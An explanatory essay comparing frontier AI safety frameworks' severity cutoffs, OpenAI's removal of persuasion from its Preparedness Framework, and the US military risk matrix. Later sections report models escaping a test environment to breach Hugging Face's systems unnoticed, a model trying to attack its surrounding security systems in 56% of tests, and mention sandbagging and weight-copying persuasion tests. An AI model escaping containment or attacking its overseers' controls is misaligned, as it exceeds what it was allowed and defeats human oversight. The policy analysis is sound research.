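# Severity cutoffs in frontier AI safety frameworks and the frequent lesser harms they leave out

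## What a severity cutoff does in a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe dangers it will test its most capable models for and which safeguards it requires before training or releasing one. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the best in existence. Companies list mostly the same dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Most frameworks leave out harms below a certain size, called the severity cutoff. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm reaches the cutoff if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

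Frontier safety frameworks are recent. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, dates Anthropic's first version to September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, whose thesis was that catastrophic risk calls for "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". In 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which sets out a way to grade such policies from A to F, could list only four: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and one from the start-up Magic.

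A summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned a practice of a few companies into an industry norm. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which such risks would be intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text defines "frontier AI" but not "severe". It separately lists good practices, including research on societal risks and ways for users to recognise AI-made images and sound, but the promise not to develop or deploy does not extend to that list.

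By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. A framework differs from a company's other rules because it can hold a model back. A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a product they can already buy, and a moderation team closes the accounts of those who break the policy. A company can delay a model for any reason, but it uses the framework to say in advance when it will.

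The promise may not bind companies firmly, because they can rewrite their own policies. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five large developers with fuller frameworks but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

### Severity, frequency and a flight of stairs

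Suppose a railway station has two hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm: worn stairs and a corroded roof beam. Severity is how bad a single event would be. A fall on the stairs usually causes a sprain or a broken wrist, while a roof collapse at rush hour would kill fifty people. Frequency is how often an event happens over a given period and among a given number of people. For example, 200 falls a year over ten million journeys is one fall per 50,000 journeys. When an event is too rare to count, an estimated probability is used instead. Suppose engineers estimate that the roof has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year.

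Expected harm is frequency multiplied by severity. If one fall in 2,000 is fatal, the stairs kill an average of 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1 people a year. The roof kills an average of 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005. On these invented numbers, the stairs are twenty times as deadly as the roof. Their aggregate harm, the sum of all the separate falls, is 2,000 accidents and about one death per decade, and probably none of them makes the news. An inspector told to check only hazards that could kill ten people at once will inspect the roof beam but not the stairs.

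There is a reason for the inspector's instructions, though. The one-in-10,000 figure for the roof is an estimate about something that has never happened. If the true chance is one in 100, the roof's expected toll rises to 0.5 deaths a year, five times that of the stairs. The estimate for the stairs can't be that wrong, because people fall down them every week and someone records the falls. Engineers in many industries deal with this problem by rating each hazard on both likelihood and severity in a table called a risk matrix, whereas a severity cutoff uses only severity.

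### Cutoffs, capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Writing on AI safety uses the word "threshold" for quite different things. A severity cutoff specifies only the size of a loss, while a risk threshold combines the size with a likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to do a given amount of economic damage.

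A capability threshold, by contrast, describes what a model can do. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpted is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That wording doesn't specify the number of likely victims or the chance that anyone will try. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 policy confused the two terms by calling levels of capability "risk thresholds".

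Developers care about risk but rely on capabilities, mostly because they can measure them. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, presents risk thresholds as the most direct link to what happens in society, but hard to apply. Aviation regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little such history and their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen. Developers therefore use capability thresholds as a compromise. Koessler and colleagues recommended a different compromise, in which a company first decides how much risk it would accept, then works out which capabilities would push the risk past that level, and monitors those capabilities in daily practice.

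When companies chose capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues found, they seemed to consider whether a model could cause large-scale harm but not how likely it was to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, gave OpenAI zero per cent on the criterion of expressing its risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability. Koessler and colleagues worried that neglecting likelihood would make thresholds too strict, since attackers may not get access to a model and society may improve its defences. That worry is fair for harms above the severity cutoff. For harms below it, neglecting likelihood makes frameworks too lenient, because a harm that is almost certain to happen gets no extra weight for being so likely.

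### From the cutoff to the test

Every later step in a frontier safety framework depends on the severity cutoff. Google DeepMind has described the reasoning most explicitly. In the passage that METR quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines its capability thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". Meta also works backwards, from a set of catastrophic outcomes to the scenarios that could produce them. A company thus uses the cutoff to choose threat scenarios, the scenarios to set capability thresholds, and the thresholds to design tests. The test results then determine whether the company must add safeguards or wait.

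OpenAI went through the later links publicly in the summer of 2026, with a model called Astra. Its framework tracks cybersecurity, among other areas. The scenarios there involve an attacker, or the model acting without permission, breaking into well-defended systems on a scale that could do severe harm. A model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

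On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the benchmark's problems might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a fresh set from 20 serious flaws disclosed only that summer in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

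OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model above the cutoff. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

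The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slower pace to both Astra's results and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Still, this is about as clear a view as outsiders get of how a framework affects a release. OpenAI set a threshold in advance, tested against it, and released the product later and with more protection than it otherwise would have.

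A lesser harm, such as a model's tendency to give some users bad medical advice, may injure only one person in each case. If the company looks for single events that could kill thousands, its threat scenarios won't include this harm. The framework will then have no capability threshold for it and no test whose result could delay the release. The company may well measure the tendency elsewhere, but the framework gives it no reason to do so.

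Capability tests would be a poor way to measure how often common harms occur. They push a model as hard as possible to find out whether it can do something at all, but the frequency of a common harm depends on what the model tends to do in ordinary conversations and on how many of those there are. Regulators have begun to allow for such tendencies, but only as an option. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the measure METR quotes, requires companies to define risk tiers by capabilities and lets them add "propensities", or tendencies.

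The omission is larger than it looks because AI services can have so many users. If a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 is seriously harmed through it each year, that is 10,000 people. The phrase "thousands of people" leaves open whether 10,000 separate cases should count as one large harm.

### Who picks the number

In a footnote, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* defines catastrophic risks as those that can result in 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs. It cites similar earlier definitions and acknowledges that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". The paper adds that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own.

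A single developer can have two cutoffs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The same figures appear in Californian law. The rubric's cutoff is 200 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for money. Dividing the money by the deaths gives $10 million per death in the rubric and $20 million in OpenAI's second document, and neither text explains why a loss of that size should be treated as equivalent to a death.

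Some arbitrariness is unavoidable and does little damage. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 48, but drivers still need a number. A two-hundredfold gap between cutoffs is harder to dismiss because it changes which scenarios a framework covers. An attack on one hospital network that killed 60 patients would meet the lower cutoff but fall far below the higher one. The lower cutoff would still exclude 60 deaths from 60 unconnected conversations, because it counts only harm from a single incident.

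Harms that are small each time but common may be left out of a framework and still be handled elsewhere. Companies also train models to refuse, monitor conversations and ban users, and courts and regulators act from outside. If one of those processes tests for the common harms before release, and someone in it can delay a model, the cutoff may just be a sensible division of labour. If they start only once complaints arrive, the harms are found only after they have hurt users. Companies in Seoul signed up to frameworks about severe risks, while Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, one of the signatories, urged in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that effort should go first to the risks "most likely to create problems".

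## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the removal of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI's framework listed persuasion beside weapons and cyberattacks. Persuasion meant a model's ability to change what people believe or get them to act on their beliefs, and it was the kind of danger Gomez wanted companies to put first. Scams and political propaganda happen every day, but few do damage on the scale of an epidemic. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, in the same revision that set five criteria for inclusion.

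### The bar and the reason for it

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers only risks of "severe harm". To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is a high bar, and says it wants the most severe risks to get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It adds that its other safety work covers many harms below the bar.

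Attention is limited, and a team responsible for every chatbot mistake could easily fail to notice when a model became able to help with a pandemic virus. But "magnitude" here means severity alone. If OpenAI divided its attention in proportion to expected harm, some lesser harms would get higher priority. Much therefore depends on the claim about other safety work.

The 2023 version of the framework used the same sum of money but was vaguer about the number of people, referring to "severe harm or death of many individuals". Fifty people could count as "many" but would fall short of the later version's threshold of thousands.

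Version 2 sorts dangers above the cutoff into two lists. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For these, OpenAI maintains threat scenarios, tests each new frontier model before release, and prepares safeguards. The Research Categories are abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and help with nuclear weapons.

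Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's top leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

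### Five tests for a tracked danger

The severity cutoff is only one of five tests a danger must pass to become a tracked category. Most of the common harms would stay outside the framework even if OpenAI set the cutoff at zero.

The least demanding test is plausibility, which requires OpenAI to be able to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the harm. Many everyday harms would pass, such as a patient taking the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it. The test excludes harms with many intermingled causes, such as a decline in trust in genuine news photographs. AI-generated pictures probably contribute to that decline, but so do politics and older kinds of fakery, and nobody can trace a particular loss of trust to one model's abilities.

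OpenAI also requires the danger to be measurable, meaning that capability evaluations can closely track the potential for harm. Bad medical advice fails this test because a model that is better at medicine will probably give fewer bad answers, so its score would rise as the danger per question fell.

Even a very large number of small frauds can fail the framework's severity test. If scammers using a model took $5,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $5 billion. The financial cutoff is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion, or 40 times as much. This comparison adds all the victims' losses together, which the definition neither requires nor forbids.

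OpenAI calls the fourth test "net new". An outcome passes only if nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI. Unfair screening of job applicants fails because employers were already using software that could do it. OpenAI presumably wants to concentrate on the danger that AI adds. AI can also add a great deal to an old danger by making it more common, and OpenAI partly allows for this by letting an outcome count as new if the scale, the cost or the type of attacker is new. A lone scammer holding 10,000 conversations at once might qualify, since that would have taken a call centre in 2021. Unfair screening by 10,000 separate employers probably would not, because each employer could have done the same before.

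Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure can put it right. Wrong advice about a tax return meets neither condition, because the user finds out months later, when a fine arrives, and can appeal or correct the return. The criterion makes sense as a rule about releases, because a company that can watch for a harm and repair it afterwards has less reason to hold a model back. But some people who could appeal never do, and a company can correct a pattern of mistakes only if it is looking for one.

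OpenAI says in another footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, partly informed these tests. Because two of the largest developers use similar criteria, a harm that fails one company's tests is unlikely to be included in the other's framework.

### How the 2023 version handled persuasion

The 2023 version tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI chose them as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical.

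For persuasion, the scale compared a model's output with what humans can produce. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes effort, such as a one-to-one doorstep conversation or a polished podcast. A model could make any content up to its own level of skill with almost no effort.

| Level | Persuasive effect of the model's content | Consequence that OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar to a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already very common |
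| Medium | Similar to typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or to a talk with a random person | A large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for biased journalism, voter drives, scams and targeted phishing |
| High | Similar to a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Strong enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

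The medium level for persuasion almost defines a frequent lesser harm. Scam emails at that level don't have to be more convincing than those a person could write, but there are far more of them.

OpenAI also sketched how it might test for these levels. Researchers could compare how much people's political beliefs shift after reading model-written or human-written articles, or after a long conversation with a digital "friend" or a real person. They could measure whether model-written appeals raise donations to charity or get more people to install a browser extension. Other sample tests targeted OpenAI's own staff. In one, a model tries to persuade employees to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a new location. OpenAI gave these tests as illustrations, with "X%" in place of results, so they show what it had in mind in 2023 but don't prove that it ran each one.

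OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower on the framework's risk scale with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. The document gives a worked example about persuasion. The preparedness team, which ran the tests, rates a newly trained model "high", and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups, and may not release it until safeguards bring the score down to medium. It can release the model once the leadership agrees to the plan, the board does not overrule it, and an outside auditor checks the score, if the company can find a suitable one.

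### Why OpenAI removed it

OpenAI gave two reasons in version 2 for removing persuasion. First, the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Second, OpenAI believes that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI did not go through the five criteria one by one for persuasion, but severity looks like the main obstacle. The definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election doesn't obviously qualify, however serious people think it is, unless someone can show that it led to a war or an economic crash. The other criteria are less clear-cut. Gifted campaigners existed in 2021, though not at close to zero cost. Voters change their minds slowly and opponents can respond, but a country can't easily rerun an election after learning that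 someone misled the voters. As for measurement, OpenAI had itself proposed a list of tests, although an experiment with charity donations is weak evidence about how people vote.

OpenAI considers the number of attacks in cybersecurity, so the fact that persuasion's harms are small and numerous does not fully explain why it removed the category. One danger it gives for the "High" cybersecurity threshold is that a model could scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and so upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Few existing cyberattacks cause anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 case for tracking persuasion was similar, but concerned inexpensive content rather than inexpensive attacks. OpenAI may have good reasons for treating the two differently, for instance that a large number of cyberattacks could bring down hospitals or power grids, but it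 did not give them in the revision.

The point about systemic solutions has some merit, because a misleading article works equally well whichever company's model wrote it, so one developer's restraint protects voters only a little. Labels that show where a picture came from can help across all models. OpenAI mentioned its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for such labels, and its support for state legislation in Florida and California.

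A rival's carelessness undercuts OpenAI's restraint on weapons and cyberattacks as well as on persuasion. Yet OpenAI kept the weapons and cyberattack categories and added an exception that lets it relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. It could have kept persuasion under the same exception instead of removing it.

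OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats. The bar for that list is lower, since an ability need only have the potential to contribute to severe harm. By leaving persuasion off both lists, OpenAI dropped the old "critical" level along with the everyday scenarios. A model at that level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which might well cause a disaster big enough to meet the cutoff.

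The 2023 persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. Version 2 still covers both, with deception in a Research Category about models that undermine their safeguards and social engineering in one about models that carry out long plans without human direction. The framework no longer covers the persuasion of voters, donors and customers.

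The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels from every category. OpenAI explained that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is partly fair, because a move from low to medium triggered nothing and OpenAI could release a model at either level. Medium did serve as the ceiling for release, but a company can set the same limit by stating what must happen at "High". Without the lower levels, the framework could no longer record that a model had become good enough to help ordinary scammers, years before it could swing an election.

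### What persuasion lost in the move

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three ways OpenAI would now handle persuasion. It would rely on its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which rules out using its products to manipulate political views. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue investigating misuse, including covert influence operations. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI added that it still studies models' persuasive and relational abilities, as well as users' emotional well-being, outside the framework.

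These are real measures, but only the Model Spec can affect a model before release, because OpenAI can train the model to follow it. The other two depend on people already using the product. For example, an investigator can close a propaganda group's accounts only after the group has opened them.

None of the three replaces what the 2023 version provided. The four written levels are gone, so no published scale now defines when a model is too persuasive. In 2023, OpenAI also committed to repeating its evaluations before, during and after training, whenever it more than doubled a model's effective computing power, and to including versions adapted for misuse with the safeguards switched off. Version 2 drops this duty for persuasion and sets no such timetable for OpenAI's continuing research on it. OpenAI is also no longer obliged to delay a release because of a model's persuasion score.

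OpenAI's promise to publish evaluations no longer covers persuasion. For major releases, the company promises to publish its evaluations in each Tracked Category, as it did with preparedness findings for six earlier releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. It may still publish persuasion results voluntarily.

Removing persuasion from the framework ended a limited protection. The 2023 version blocked release only when a model reached "high", a level comparable to someone who can change a whole country's mind. A model at "medium", where OpenAI expected it to help scammers and phishers, could still be released. For the most common kinds of harmful persuasion, the framework therefore provided for measuring and publicizing the risk but not for blocking release.

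OpenAI does test for some lesser harms outside the framework, as the footnote claims. In its safety overview for Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model acts more safely than its predecessor when users ask for help with fraud, and that it applies age limits more consistently for users under 18. Customers can use such comparisons to see whether a new model is better than the last one, but the overview gives no score at which OpenAI would have withheld Astra for being too helpful to fraudsters. For cyberattacks, the company had published its threshold more than a year earlier.

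### The Hugging Face breach and the decision to rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that no OpenAI employee had directed the models to do this, and that nobody at the company knew for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. A highly capable research model that OpenAI had kept for internal use was mainly responsible.

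OpenAI said the breach did not involve Astra, which reached the edge of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity a few weeks later. On 18 August the company cited both events when it announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted an approach that connected its safeguards across training and deployment and better reflected the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in.

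Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building and that most of its text dated from December 2023. That date is slightly misleading, because the April 2025 revision had already changed the definition of harm, the list of categories and the number of levels. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

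It is also unclear how many people remain to do the work that the 2023 version gave to a dedicated preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Astra's results would probably have led to a new version of the framework even without the breach. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the breach and Astra's results, the company stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the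 first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI released Astra without updating the framework first. It judged the model's safeguards sufficient under the existing version.

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes safeguards by stage: closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had said in August that a new version of the framework would cover much the same topics, but it published this document as a statement about safety practice. Version 2's definition of severe harm is therefore still current. That definition applies only to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines catastrophic risk differently,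 though when OpenAI (2026) published it, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### A small incident in a tracked category

The breach was tiny by version 2's definition of severe harm. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power after the breach. The request is not an estimate of the damage, and OpenAI had not agreed to it at the time. Even if the damage had been that large, it would have been one two-thousandth of $200 billion.

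OpenAI nevertheless treated the breach as a reason to change its rules, and it was right to. The framework already covered cyberattacks by a model acting without permission, so staff could read a break-in at one company as a small example of what might later happen to a power grid. The severity cutoff had determined which categories OpenAI tracked, but within a category, even a minor incident could count as a warning of a major one.

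OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer has a persuasion category that a minor incident could inform. If scammers used an OpenAI model to take $100 million from pensioners, the company would presumably ban them and might face years of legal work. But the fraud would not make any scenario in the framework more credible or require anyone to reconsider a threshold before the next release. By removing the category, OpenAI lost a reason to treat small cases of manipulation as early signs of the extreme kind it had once called critical.

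One case can't prove much about how OpenAI weighs small incidents in general. The breach hit another company, went unnoticed for days and made headlines around the world. Any firm might rewrite its policies after that, whatever categories it tracked. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

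The planned changes do, however, closely match the breach. The research model went unnoticed partly because OpenAI was not monitoring it. Constantin reported that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI plans to extend its safeguards to earlier stages of a model's development. It did not announce that it would lower the severity cutoff or restore persuasion to the framework, so these changes would protect more people from a model in training without covering more kinds of harm.

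The breach also led OpenAI to measure how often models misbehave. The company built a test in which a model given very hard cybersecurity tasks could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI reported that Astra never did.

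In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now tests how often its models take unauthorised actions and publishes the rates. It has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use before most of its staff have access. The same methods would suit manipulation and fraud, where the frequency of small harms matters at least as much.

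## The US military's risk matrix, which rates severity and frequency together

A company that knows how often its models misbehave still has to decide how much a common small harm matters compared with a rare large one. The US military has a standard procedure for this. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) describes how staff and contractors should find and rate the hazards in a military system, from design to disposal. Engineers look up each hazard's severity and probability in a risk matrix, and the resulting risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

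The newest edition is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Change 1 dealt with harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon slide presentation by DeLuca and Vega (2024). They also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a version F might follow. Version F seems not to have appeared yet, since safety rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, still referred to Change 1. The matrix will probably survive any revision, because slides from a National Defense Industrial Association (2023) conference list a compatible matrix and formal acceptance of risk among the things any replacement must have.

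### One death is a catastrophe

The 2012 text has four severity classes.

| Class | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Less than $100,000 |

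A single death or a $10 million loss is enough to put a hazard in the military's top class, and a parallel scale covers environmental damage. OpenAI's cutoff starts at thousands of deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its financial limit is at least 20,000 times the military's. Unlike OpenAI's cutoff, the military scale also includes minor harms. Even a cut that causes no missed workday has a class, so an engineer can't leave it out of the analysis for being small.

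Each severity class describes a single mishap. The probability levels account for how often mishaps happen, and the standard describes each level both for an individual item, such as one truck, and for a whole fleet. An appendix adds example figures.

| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
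| Probable | Several times | Frequently | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | So unlikely that engineers can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible | Less than 1 in a million |
| Eliminated | Impossible | Impossible | None |

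The two descriptions in each row agree only for fleets of a certain size. If a fault has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a mishap over a truck's life, a fleet of 5,000 trucks will have about five mishaps, and "occasional" fits both the truck and the fleet. If each of a billion users of an AI service faced the same chance, there would be about a million mishaps. The standard therefore tells engineers to define the size of the fleet and what they are counting mishaps against, such as flight hours, missile firings or years of service.

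### Where a sprained wrist ranks with a death

The matrix turns each pair of ratings into one of four risk levels.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

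Suppose a hatch keeps spraining mechanics' wrists, so that they miss a day or two of work. That is a frequent marginal hazard, which the matrix rates Serious. An ejection seat with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a pilot over its life is a remote catastrophic hazard, also rated Serious. If the chance were below one in a million, the seat would be rated Medium, below the hatch. A frequent negligible hazard, such as a panel that gives people small cuts every day, is also rated Medium.

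A marginal hazard never ranks High, and a negligible one never ranks above Medium, however often it occurs. A catastrophic hazard ranks at least Medium until engineers eliminate it. The matrix therefore gives more weight to severity than to frequency, but it still ranks every harm.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, sets out who can accept a risk of each rank. The programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks need acceptance at the level of the programme executive officer, and High risks need it from the acquisition executive of the service concerned or of the whole department. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree. These approvals are required before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard, and again if later mishaps show that the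 risk is higher than people thought.

The sprained wrists and the ejection seat therefore go to the same official for a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a comparable decision only for its tracked categories. The military process doesn't forbid anything, since an executive can accept even a High risk, but it makes the decision traceable to a person.

Before anyone signs off on a risk, engineers must try to reduce it. The standard ranks eliminating the hazard through design as the best method, followed by design changes that make it rarer or milder, protective devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on signs and training alone. A line under a chat window reminding users to check important facts would count as a sign.

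For software, engineers first rate each safety-related function by severity and by how much control the software has, without considering how likely a failure is. This rating determines how much analysis and testing the function needs. AI developers do something similar when they choose capability thresholds by severity alone. But military engineers do consider likelihood after testing, when they judge how much the software adds to the risk of a mishap. An official then has to accept that risk like any other.

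### Three hazards and a billion users

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that frontier AI fits the basic definition of a safety-critical system in some uses. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, but neglected much of the risk management that supports it in other industries.

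Suppose a developer applied the military matrix to an AI service with a billion users and found three hazards. Hazard A is a cyberattack on water supplies, with a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people. Hazard B is bad medical advice, which kills one user in five million each year, always in separate cases. Hazard C is an engineered epidemic, with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10 million people. All the numbers are invented.

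| | Deaths per event | Events per year | Expected deaths per year | Above a cutoff of thousands of deaths per event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A (water) | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 | Yes |
| Hazard B (advice) | 1 | 200 | 200 | No |
| Hazard C (epidemic) | 10 million | 0.001 | 10,000 | Yes |

A severity cutoff of thousands of deaths per event covers the epidemic, which is by far the worst of the three, and the water attack. It leaves out the medical advice, even though that kills four times as many people on average as the water attack.

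The matrix rates the medical advice High, because one death is enough for the catastrophic class and, with 200 cases a year, the service experiences it continuously. It handles the epidemic less well. The top severity class has no upper limit, so 10 million deaths are rated catastrophic, the same as one. On the appendix's example figures, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 is "occasional", which makes the epidemic High too, although its expected deaths are 50 times those of the medical advice. If the engineers go by the fleet descriptions instead, the epidemic is at most "unlikely, but reasonable to expect", which makes it Serious, one level below the medical advice.

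The matrix's top severity class has no upper limit. This presumably mattered little for trucks and aircraft, which seldom kill more than the people in or near them, but it is a serious flaw when rating anything that might cause an epidemic.

The ratings also depend heavily on the unit of counting. If the engineers estimate each user's chance of dying in a given year, and assume that all the victims are users, the results are one in 100,000 for the epidemic, one in five million for the medical advice and one in 20 million for the water attack. The epidemic is now remote and Serious, which correctly ranks it above the others. The advice and the water attack are both improbable, so they fall to Medium, which the programme manager can accept alone. Dividing the 200 deaths a year from medical advice by a billion users therefore moves the decision from the head of acquisitions to the programme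 manager.

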